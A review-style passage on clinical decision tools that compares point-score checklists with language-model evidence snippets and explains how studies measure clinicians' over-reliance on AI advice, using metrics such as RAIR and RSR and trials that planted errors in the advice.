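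Even that narrower result is uncertain. Twelve of 18 is 67%, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 44% to 84%. The 72 judgments came from the same 18 people, four each, so the very small p-values reported for them are too low. The two methods also produced different items. Participants liked that AgentScore used ratios they knew from practice, such as heart rate divided by blood pressure, and that familiarity may have swayed them as much as the weights did.

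The clinicians' ratings of general statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, are in some ways more useful. Agreement with "I would trust a clinical scoring system generated by AI" averaged 2.72, but rose to 4.39 when the statement added that the system had been externally validated on 50,000 patients, meaning tested on patients whose data were not used to build it. Willingness to use a checklist with one point per item averaged 4.33, compared with 3.89 for a score that needs mental arithmetic. These are different questions, but the gap for validation (1.67) is much larger than the gap for arithmetic (0.44).

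The question about validation gave the size of the validation but not its result. Clinicians need the result to know whether a tool works, because an externally validated tool can still perform poorly. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues used British data to build a checklist for predicting death from cystic fibrosis. When they tested it on Canadian patients, its AUROC was about 60, where 50 is equivalent to guessing, although it still beat the transplant criteria they compared it with.

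Memorability, one of the main arguments for such short checklists, got an average importance rating of 3.22, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This result and the poor recall of the ankle rules suggest that being able to do the sum in one's head matters less than it used to. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues accept that unequal weights are fine when software computes the score in advance. Even then, it is still valuable that a doctor can check the sum if the total looks wrong.

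### Adding a familiar scale to a prediction

Kovalchuk and colleagues built a machine-learning model that estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years. Nineteen physicians in Saint Petersburg each reviewed about 30 anonymized cases, and for each case they saw one of three displays, chosen at random. The first showed only the model's estimate. The second added the result from FINDRISK, a questionnaire-based diabetes score already used in Russia. The third added both the FINDRISK result and a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered the model's estimate. The physicians rated each case from 1 to 5.

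| Display | Agree with the estimate | Understand it | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4.11 | 4.40 | 4.08 |
| Model and FINDRISK | 3.75 | 4.16 | 3.87 |
| Model, FINDRISK and chart | 3.90 | 4.20 | 3.87 |

The researchers had expected the opposite order, with the fullest display ranked highest. They concluded that physicians trusted the bare model blindly and that a familiar scale made them more critical. That is plausible, but these ratings do not measure accuracy. Physicians disagreed with the model in 13% of all cases, and the patients' later records showed that the model was right in 66% of those. If the scale did make physicians more critical, some of the extra criticism may have been under-reliance. The researchers do not break these figures down by display, so we cannot tell.

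Part of the drop also has a simpler explanation: FINDRISK estimates risk over ten years and the model over five. A patient with a 3% chance of developing diabetes each year has a 14% risk over five years and a 26% risk over ten. A physician who saw those two numbers side by side might well conclude that one was wrong, even though both could be exactly right.

Nobody in the study saw FINDRISK alone, so the study did not test whether physicians prefer the scale to the model. In interviews, several physicians said they valued having a standard scale to refer to because research and guidelines support it, though one thought FINDRISK might lack the data to assess risk properly. But when 16 of the physicians rated the statement that they trusted the system because it referred to standard scales, the median was 3 out of 5, the midpoint.

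### Seeing the formula and seeing the mistake

An additive model is supposed to help people catch errors because they can see each part of the sum. One of AgentScore's checklists illustrates the errors they could catch. It flags patients with heart failure as being at high risk of dying in hospital if they score 3 or more. Here is the checklist applied to two invented patients.

| Item, 1 point each | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
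|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicarbonate divided by chloride below 0.2 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| White cells 10 or more, and bicarbonate 25 or less | 12 and 22 | 1 | 25 and 22 | 1 |
| Blood urea nitrogen 30 or more | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Creatinine from 1.5 to 5.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Emergency or urgent admission | no | 0 | no | 0 |
| White cells from 10 to 20 | 12 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | | 2 |

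Patient B has worse kidney function and a higher white cell count, but falls below the threshold because two of the items have upper limits. There may be a reason for these limits in the data. Perhaps many patients with very high creatinine were on long-term dialysis, but a doctor could not learn that from the checklist. The rules had passed both a statistical test and a plausibility check by a language model.

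Anyone who works through the items can find this problem, whereas finding it in a neural network would be much harder. But people often miss such problems. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran online experiments in which 3,800 lay participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some could see the model's inputs and weights, while others got the same predictions without seeing how it worked. Those who saw a simple, open model were better at predicting its output. However, they did not follow it more closely, and they were worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded them.

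The experiments undercut the assumption that a visible formula is enough to protect against over-reliance. However, pricing apartments is very different from diagnosing patients, and a doctor knows far more about patients than most people know about New York apartments. Clinical teams that want protection against over-reliance need to test whether a visible formula provides it.

Lahav and colleagues provide another reason for caution. They showed 14 doctors several kinds of evidence about their heart-failure network. The doctors rated linear approximations, which restate a complex model as a list of weighted factors, as the least useful. Thirty machine-learning experts had expected doctors to find these about as useful as decision trees. The doctors seemed to respond better to a tool that let them change a patient's details and see how the predicted risk changed. The longest sequence of information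 also produced less confidence than some shorter ones.

Fourteen doctors are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers say they need more participants for statistically significant results. A linear approximation is also not a real point score, since it only imitates another model. The study's aim is a problem too, because the software was learning which sequence of evidence would raise doctors' confidence the most, regardless of whether the prediction was right. A display chosen that way could increase over-reliance.

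### What clinicians want from written evidence

Clinicians who judge language-model output want much the same things from it that Wyatt and Altman said clinicians wanted from prognostic models. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians assessed written analyses of nine cases. Six language models and three groups of physicians had produced the analyses by questioning a simulated patient and then proposing a diagnosis and treatment. The assessors, who could see the reference answer, scored each analysis on seven qualities and ranked the analyses for each case.

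The researchers then estimated how strongly each quality influenced the rankings. Clinical acceptability, which covers whether the advice is practical and accounts for risk, had the largest weight (0.58), followed by the logic of the questions asked of the patient (0.44) and the accuracy of the diagnosis (0.36). These physicians clearly wanted more than a correct diagnosis, though the exact order of the three qualities is uncertain because the standard errors are 0.07 to 0.08.

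The physicians explained why in their comments. One complained that a model had suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. In a rare neurological case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the diagnosis that most of the other models missed, but could not support it with evidence. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the physicians' skepticism comes from not seeing how a model gathered its evidence, and call for systems that show the support for each conclusion. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study and may ask better questions.

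Evidence snippets only partly meet this wish. A snippet about a cough and weight loss shows what the system found, but the physician who objected to the tuberculosis diagnosis wanted to know whether anyone had tested for the bacteria. To answer that, the system would have to list the tests it searched for and did not find.

*DIAGLINK* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic assistant that combines a language model with a database of medical facts. Clinicians consulted during its design made similar requests, saying that a diagnosis on its own was inadequate. The interface therefore shows the reasoning steps, which the physician can edit, and links them to expert-reviewed facts, with the reviewer's name and the review date. One of the two experts interviewed about the finished system said he rarely used GPT in his daily work because he could not rely on a diagnosis without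 enough justification or on facts that came only from the model's training.

In a test of the system with 12 physicians and people acting as patients, physicians' trust in a suggested diagnosis averaged 81 out of 100 when it was correct and 30 when it was not. The visible evidence may not explain this difference, because the screen also showed the system's estimate of how likely each diagnosis was, which averaged 67 for correct suggestions and 36 for incorrect ones. The physicians may have followed that estimate or used what they already knew.

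Neither study offered clinicians a point score as an alternative to written evidence. The clinicians wanted visible reasoning and traceable sources, but this does not clearly favor text, since a score meets some of those wishes quite well.

### Comparing the options property by property

None of the studies above compared the diagnoses of clinicians given a point score with those of clinicians given evidence snippets for the same patients. The comparison below is therefore based on how the tools work. The last column describes a system like the one by McInerney and colleagues.

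| Property | Point score | Snippets alone | Snippets with a calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | Yes, a few named findings | No, depends on what the notes contain | No, and the number of snippets varies too |
| Arithmetic checkable by hand | Yes | There is none; the reader weighs the evidence | The final sum, but not how the network weighted each snippet |
| External validation | Straightforward, because the formula stays the same | Needs checks of support and omissions at each site | Possible for one fixed version of the whole system |
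| Same output for the same patient | Yes, if the inputs agree | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Coverage of unusual facts | None outside the listed items | Good, if the system looks for them | Good, but the weight of a rare fact is unreliable |
| Effort to verify | Low: check a few values | High: open the source of each snippet | High, and the weights remain hard to judge |

Fixed inputs make a point score predictable, but the score performs worse when an input is missing. When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues removed a quarter of the measurements at random, the average AUROC of their checklists for predicting death in intensive care fell from 73.8 to 68.8. A doctor can at least see that a box on a checklist is empty, but can't see from a set of snippets that a note is missing.

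A doctor can repeat the last step of the risk calculation only if the display explains that the formula averages the snippets' contributions. Even then, repeating the arithmetic does not show why a sentence about atrial fibrillation should count for +1.5 and not +0.5, which is the more important question. The weights in a point score may be crude, but an expert committee can discuss them.

Scores have their strongest advantage in external validation. CURB-65 has had the same five items since 2003, so each new study adds to what is known about it. The evidence a language-model system produces can change with any change to its model version, prompts, search software or method of ranking results. If a vendor replaces the model every few months, a validation study may describe a version that is no longer in use by the time the study is published. A hospital that wants something like the "50,000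 patients" that reassured clinicians in the AgentScore survey should ask which version the vendor tested and what happens after an update.

Neither point scores nor written evidence is perfectly reproducible. Two doctors may disagree about whether a patient is confused, so their totals differ by a point, but they can find the cause in seconds. When a language model produces different snippets from an unchanged record, the cause is much harder to find. Developers can reduce this variation by fixing the model version and turning off randomness in its word choice.

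If opening and reading a snippet's source takes 20 seconds, checking ten snippets takes more than three minutes. That is longer than the clinicians in the study by McInerney and colleagues spent on a whole record. Doctors will not do this for every patient, but they can check the five values behind a CURB-65 score in a fraction of that time.

### Which questions suit which tool

A point score suits a decision that comes up often, depends on the same few findings each time and has a clear outcome. Examples include deciding whether a patient with pneumonia can go home and whom to send for a diabetes blood test. The main danger in such cases is inconsistency between doctors, which a fixed formula reduces.

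Snippets are better for open questions, such as what else could explain the symptoms or what everyone has overlooked in a long record. In one case that Zhou and colleagues used, a patient with scarred lungs had long taken a nightly antibiotic to prevent urinary infections but could not remember its name. The drug was nitrofurantoin, and it had caused the scarring. Neither the system nor the physician using it had this diagnosis among their top three, although the system did recommend identifying the antibiotic. A general score for lung disease is unlikely to include an item for nitrofurantoin. A snippet from an old prescription could have supplied the name, and a cited answer from the literature could then have confirmed that the drug damages the lungs.

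Doctors face both kinds of question with many patients. When a patient has suspected pneumonia, a doctor might use snippets to consider other causes, then use a score to judge the severity once the diagnosis is reasonably secure. The software can also combine the two by filling in the score and showing the sentence or laboratory result behind each point. If the language model has mistaken long-standing dementia for new confusion, the doctor can see the sentence and remove the point. This keeps a formula that other hospitals have tested and leaves the doctor only a few passages to verify. The hospital still has to check how often the software fills in items wrongly, because people filled them in when the score was originally validated.

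Doctors should keep the score's total separate from other evidence. If a snippet shows that a patient with a low pneumonia score recently had chemotherapy, that may be a good reason to admit the patient, but not to add a point, because the published death rates apply only to totals calculated from the original items. The doctor should leave the total as it is and record why the decision departs from it. If the screen also shows a risk calculated by a model, the labels should state the outcome and time period for both numbers, so that doctors do not mistake a difference in definition for a disagreement about the patient.

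## Measuring trust and over-reliance

A hospital needs to know what its doctors will do when the tool is wrong, whether it chooses a point score, written evidence or both. To measure this, researchers need to know what each doctor thought before seeing the advice, as well as the final diagnosis. If a doctor and the tool both answer pulmonary edema and the patient has pneumonia, the final diagnosis alone doesn't show whether the doctor followed bad advice or made the same mistake unaided.

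### A test that can detect over-reliance

The usual test asks for the diagnosis twice:

1. The doctor reads the case and records a diagnosis without any advice.
2. The system shows its diagnosis and the evidence for it.
3. The doctor records a final diagnosis, which may be the same one or a new one.
4. The researchers compare both answers and the advice with a reference diagnosis, and sort the cases by who was right at first.

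When the doctor and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell which of them the doctor relied on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave those cases out and calculate two shares from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to the AI's answer.
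- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept the right answer.

A doctor who always knew whom to believe would score 100% on both. A low RAIR means under-reliance, and a low RSR means over-reliance.

Here is an invented study with 200 decisions. It assumes that doctors keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

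| At first | Decisions | Doctor right at first | Doctor right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 40 | 0 | 26 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 140 | 154 |

RAIR is 26 out of 40, or 65%, and RSR is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, but this gain hides the 12 right answers that doctors gave up in the 20 cases where they were right at first and the advice was wrong ("exposures").

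Suppose the hospital uses a weaker model that produces 40 exposures, while the doctors start with the same 140 right answers and behave as before. They still gain 26 right answers but now lose 24, so accuracy rises by only 1 point. With 44 or more exposures, they would be slightly less accurate than they were at the start.

The calculation works for any mix of cases:

change in accuracy = RAIR × *a* − (1 − RSR) × *b*

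where *a* is the share of all decisions in which the doctor is wrong and the AI right, and *b* is the share in which the doctor is right and the AI wrong. In the first version this is 0.65 × 20% − 0.60 × 10%, or 7 points. A hospital can put in its own estimates of *a* and *b*, provided its doctors would behave like those in the study. That is a real assumption. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, cite an experiment in which people over-relied on highly accurate systems and under-relied on weaker ones, so both rates may shift when the model changes.

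In the first version, the AI alone was right 160 times (80%), more often than the doctors were with its help. Doctors who accepted all its advice would also have reached 80%, with an RSR of zero. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that an intervention can raise accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often. Doctors do better than the AI only if they keep a right answer against wrong advice (8 times here) more often than they reject correct advice (14 times here).

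### One result, several percentages

Studies use the word over-reliance for different calculations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten used an older one, which counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice, including cases where the person had made the same mistake before seeing it. The invented study can yield any of these figures:

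| What the study counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost, among exposures | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Wrong final answers, among all cases with wrong advice | 32 of 40 | 80% |
| Right answers lost, among all right first answers | 12 of 140 | 9% |
| Right answers lost, among all decisions | 12 of 200 | 6% |

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images. They report that wrong advice overturned right assessments at a rate of about 7%, and cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%. Readers can't compare these rates with an RSR of 40%, or conclude from the comparison that they are harmless, without knowing what each percentage is a share of.

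Two other common measures ignore who was right. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), the switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. In the invented study, doctors switched in 38 of the 60 disagreements, a figure that mixes 26 good decisions with 12 bad ones. Weight of advice does the same job for estimates on a continuous scale:

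weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A doctor who first puts the risk of pulmonary edema at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The measure suits systems that display a risk, but it is undefined when the doctor and the AI start from the same number. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of general practitioners estimating cancer risk in which the weight of advice averaged about 0.54. Whether the doctor should have moved halfway depends on how accurate the AI was.

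Combining RAIR and RSR into one score can hide how often people follow the AI's advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested ways to improve reliance on language models, divides the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The invented study scores 65/60, or 1.08. A group that ignored most of the AI's advice, following 13% of the correct advice and 12% of the wrong advice, would get the same score.

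The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people did not override wrong advice more often (40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them). A developer who saw only the combined measure might conclude that the explanations helped people catch errors.

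### Where the wrong advice comes from

Researchers can use the mistakes a system makes on its own or insert mistakes deliberately. Chanda and colleagues used CORA's own mistakes, so the errors were realistic. But with this approach, doctors see wrong advice only rarely. Models also tend to fail on hard cases, where doctors are more likely to be wrong, so the cases with wrong advice differ in difficulty from those with right advice.

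Researchers can solve this problem by planting errors, giving some doctors correct advice and others wrong advice about the same patient. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial designed to measure automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), describes the intervention as recommendations "with Hallucinations". Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the product's real ones, so it would help to take them from a log of its past mistakes.

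The share of wrong advice in a study also affects its results. Schemmer and colleagues asked lay participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a classifier that was 86% accurate, but chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This exposes participants to wrong advice many times, but accuracy in such a study does not predict accuracy in use. Participants who notice frequent errors may also become more suspicious than they would be of a system that is usually right.

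Written evidence complicates measurement further because the diagnosis can be right and the snippet false, or the other way round. RAIR and RSR classify only the diagnosis, so they count it as a success when a doctor accepts a correct diagnosis of pulmonary edema because of an invented history of heart failure. The false history may still affect the next decision. Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that vary the diagnosis and the evidence separately, which requires planting the evidence. These experiments would pair right and wrong diagnoses with evidence that supports them, evidence that is merely on the same topic, evidence that contradicts them, or no evidence.

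### When doctors see the advice

In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 papers included an experiment in which people answered before seeing the advice. This design is the most direct way to calculate RSR, but it changes the task, because someone who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this reduces over-reliance and may explain why their participants took so little correct advice. RSR measured this way is therefore probably higher than it would be in a clinic where the advice is already on the screen when the doctor opens the record.

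Answering first also nearly rules out errors of omission, where a doctor misses something because the system didn't flag it, since the doctor has already searched the whole record unaided. But some doctors would change their minds on a second look even without the system. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate CORA's effect from such reconsideration, since no group in their study answered twice without CORA.

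Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the unaided and the assisted estimates. This gap made the pathologists less likely to remember and defend their first answers. But people sometimes change their answers after two weeks even without assistance, so some of the overturned answers may be ordinary variation.

Researchers can instead compare parallel groups, one given wrong advice and the other given correct advice or none. Doctors can then see the advice from the start, as many would in practice, and errors of omission can appear. However, this design doesn't record what each doctor would have answered alone, so researchers can estimate the average harm but not RSR. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given erroneous advice named the correct top diagnosis less often than the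 control group (76.1% against 90.5%). This difference shows that the advice did harm, but not how many right answers it overturned.

Trials with parallel groups also need enough doctors, because differences in skill between the groups add noise. *Trust or Verify?*, the same trial's entry in a social science registry, lists a planned size of 25 doctors per group, which was expected to be enough to detect differences of 8 percentage points or more in the diagnostic reasoning score. A trial of that size could easily fail to detect a slight reduction in over-reliance from a display.

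### Who takes part, and on what cases

Twenty of the 22 papers reviewed by Raees and Papangelis tested lay people, and seven used a simulated AI. Lay participants are a poor substitute for doctors here because RSR depends on why someone was right at first. In the hotel study, people judged about 55% of the reviews correctly on their own, when guessing would give 50%. Many of their right answers must have been luck, so they had little reason to defend them, whereas a cardiologist who has recognized heart failure has reason to defend that diagnosis.

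Written cases, or vignettes, let researchers test doctors against a known answer without risk to patients. But someone has already selected the relevant facts, and the doctors face no consequences for a wrong answer. CORA's cases were multiple-choice questions, so the doctors also saw a list of possible answers, which they would not have with a real patient. Time pressure is often missing as well. Rosbach and colleagues added it for half of their images and found that wrong advice overturned correct assessments no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

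With real patients, researchers can't ethically plant a dangerous error. The true diagnosis may emerge weeks later or never, and few doctors record what they thought before they saw the model's output. Researchers could reasonably measure RSR first on vignettes taken from the hospital's own records, then observe real use for signs that doctors behave differently there.

### How few cases RSR rests on

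Of CORA's 736 decisions, only 48 were exposures. The doctors kept their right answer in 31 of them, an RSR of 65% (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%). RAIR was more certain because it was based on 171 decisions. Dividing the 48 further, by specialty or by type of evidence, leaves very small groups.

The doctors also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but RSR includes only 17 of these. In the other six cases, CORA had also given the right answer. These may have been slips, or something in the cited passages may have made the doctor doubt the answer. A study should report such cases separately, because RAIR and RSR both leave them out.

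In the invented study, 8 out of 20 gives an RSR of 40%, with a rough confidence interval from 22% to 61%, so the doctors might be giving in to wrong advice in most cases or in fewer than half. If one decision in ten is an exposure, measuring an RSR of 40% to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 900 decisions, even assuming the decisions are independent. If the same three wrong answers account for most of the exposures, the result mainly reflects how doctors respond to those three answers.

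### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Questionnaires take much less work than the methods above. A typical item is "I think I can trust the AI," rated from 1 to 7. Schemmer and colleagues asked four such questions after their participants had finished the hotel reviews. Half of the participants had also seen which words influenced the classifier.

| | Advice alone | Advice with highlighted words |
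|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 30% | 39% |
| RSR | 72% | 69% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Highlighting increased the use of correct advice, although the result was borderline (p = 0.05), without a matching change in trust scores. Participants with higher trust followed more correct advice (standardized coefficient of 0.06 for RAIR) but also more wrong advice (−0.05 for RSR). Both links were statistically clear but very weak. Raising trust would therefore be a doubtful goal even if it were easy.

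*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger link, a moderate correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425). Stated reliance therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed recommendations, and that frequency doesn't show whether they followed the correct ones. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to state lower reliance. If clinicians are similar, a display that gets them to check the evidence could score lower on a trust questionnaire than one they accept without checking.

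Trust and reliance don't match partly because trust concerns the system as a whole, while reliance is a decision about one patient. Schoeffer and colleagues add that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence affect reliance.

Research on medical AI nevertheless relies heavily on opinions. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and observed that most papers in the field concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. The studies had 34.5 participants on average, and about half of the quantitative ones had 16 or fewer, which is rarely enough to estimate RSR. Only four used text data, so even the behavioral results provide little information about written evidence. The reviewers also classified each measure by what participants were asked, regardless of its name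 in the study. Buyers should likewise check what participants were asked when a vendor reports a "trust score".

Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why clinicians avoid a tool or what they find confusing.

### What clicks and time can add

RSR shows that a doctor gave up a right answer, but not whether the doctor checked the evidence first. A test for automation bias therefore needs a record of what the doctor looked at. Software can log whether the doctor opened a snippet's source before the final answer, how long it stayed open, and whether the doctor looked elsewhere in the chart.

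Suppose that in 9 of the 12 lost cases the doctor never opened the source, and in the other 3 the doctor read it and was still persuaded. The 9 cases suggest a problem with effort or habit, which a better display or training might fix. The other 3 suggest that the evidence itself was misleading, and that asking doctors to check more carefully would not help much.

These traces are easy to misread. A doctor may open a window without reading it, or skip the surgical note because they already know about the patient's bypass operation. A long pause may mean careful thought or a phone call. Comparing each doctor with their own usual pace helps, as does timing the first answer as well as the second. If doctors spend less and less time on the case before the advice appears, they may have started to wait for it.

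A study that makes doctors look at the evidence loses much of the information about how they would check it by choice. CORA's doctors had to rate every cited passage before giving a final answer. Chanda and colleagues had also highlighted the relevant sentences and removed the names of the guidelines and textbooks. The resulting RSR describes doctors who have looked at every source, which few will do on a busy ward. Leaving the choice to the doctors is more realistic, but those who open a source are probably the ones who were already unsure, so their results do not show how opening it would affect the others. Researchers can address this by randomly assigning some cases to compulsory viewing.

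### A checklist for published studies

1. Look for a first answer without advice, or a comparison group that did not receive the wrong advice. With neither, the study cannot distinguish over-reliance from mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.
2. Find the number of right answers that became wrong. If the paper gives only accuracy before and after, ask the researchers for the full table.
3. Count the exposures behind the RSR, and the doctors and separate cases that supplied them. With fewer than about 50 exposures, treat the rate as a rough indication.
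4. Check what each percentage is a share of before comparing two studies.
5. Note how often the advice was wrong and whether the errors were the product's own. Then redo the accuracy calculation with the error rate expected locally, and again with twice that rate.
6. Check that the participants were clinicians who would use the tool, working on cases they would normally see and under realistic time limits.
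7. See whether they had to read the evidence or could ignore it, and whether the study recorded what they opened.
8. For a system that writes evidence, look for cases in which the diagnosis was right and the evidence wrong. Few studies will have them, so a hospital may need to run this part itself.
9. If the main result is that clinicians trust the system, treat it as a finding about their opinions, and ask what they did when the system was wrong.

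## What clinicians do when the evidence is right and when it is wrong

Doctors who used CORA, the dermatology system that cites passages with its answers, corrected many of their mistakes but also changed some right answers to wrong ones. For the 2026 test, Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had practiced for at least ten years since residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone and could revise each answer after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

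Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and one did worse.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

Physicians changed almost five answers from wrong to right for every one they changed from right to wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), and that all 110 corrections occurred when CORA was right. In the 44 decisions where CORA and the physician were both wrong at first, no physician switched to the right answer. This suggests that reconsidering an answer did little by itself, although those questions were probably harder, and a wrong suggestion may have discouraged further thought.

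Wrong answers could be more common in difficult cases. CORA with the same language model, Llama-4 Scout, correctly answered only 62.2% of open-ended questions from recent case reports. The two scores are not strictly comparable because only one test offered answer options, but physicians who consult such a system about unusual patients should still expect more errors than the physicians in this test saw.

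### When a citation seems to support the answer

Before giving a final answer, each physician judged whether each cited passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. The table covers only decisions where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
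| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians followed CORA's advice more often when a citation seemed to support it, whether or not the advice was correct. With perceived support, they followed 77% of the correct advice and 65% of the wrong advice. Without it, they followed 34% and 8%.

The results for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for keeping a right answer is 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

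It is also unclear whether the citations caused the difference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have read the passages more generously. Physicians' knowledge could also have contributed. A dermatologist who knows a disease well is more likely to notice that a passage leaves out the decisive point, and would probably have kept the right answer anyway. The questions differed too. Some wrong answers are plausible enough that the passages cited for them also seem plausible and physicians agree with them.

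Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that pair the same answer with different evidence or none. The experiments would distinguish between these possibilities if physicians were randomly assigned to versions. The groups would then have similar knowledge and initial doubt on average, so a difference in how many physicians kept their right answers would be an effect of the evidence. To detect a fall from 90% to 70% in the share of right answers kept, a study would need roughly 60 initially right answers per group, and more if each physician supplied several.

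Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's answer when the answer was wrong. This holds only if the answer keys, most of which came from public collections of exam questions, are correct and current. If a guideline has changed since someone wrote the question, a physician who switches to CORA's answer because of a good citation would count as over-relying. Someone should check the 15 supported wrong answers that physicians adopted, since even a few outdated keys would change the result.

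### Written reasons and heat maps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, randomized the form of the explanation. The researchers asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. Participants were trained to read X-rays, but the study did not target specialist radiologists. For each image, the system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

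Every participant saw 20 images with each of four displays: the suggestion alone, the suggestion with a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the model, the suggestion with a short written reason, and the suggestion with both. The researchers chose the images so that 70% of the suggestions were correct. Three radiologists had judged the suggestions and rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

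Accuracy across all images did not differ significantly between the displays. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants with only a written reason were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with only a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. They also agreed with the system slightly more often overall (67.3%, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays). The researchers call this severe over-reliance, which seems too strong for differences of this size.

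When the system's suggestion was wrong, participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it if the system gave a largely correct written reason than if it gave none. For example, a system may correctly describe a hazy area at the base of a lung but cite it as evidence of pneumonia when the haze is actually fluid.

On average, participants liked the written reasons best, followed by written reasons with a heat map, no explanation, and the heat map alone. They also thought the system with heat maps was less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had given all four versions the same accuracy. Here too, opinions of a system were a poor guide to its effect.

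The model that wrote the text was small and trained on radiology reports, so the exact figures may not apply to current language models. Participants also did not give an answer before seeing the suggestions, so some of their agreement with wrong suggestions came from mistakes they would have made anyway.

Later findings do not show that pictures are generally safer than text. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses. They also cite an experiment with non-experts in which citations raised trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked them at random. That experiment measured the trust people reported, not whether they gave up correct answers.

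### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues planted errors in a language model's advice and let doctors decide whether to read it. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in *NEJM AI*, included 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could use ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

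Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. Blinded assessors scored the physicians' diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

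The effect of each error was probably larger than 14 points. If the average covers all six vignettes, and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the group assigned to receive errors must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research for doctors, also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors.

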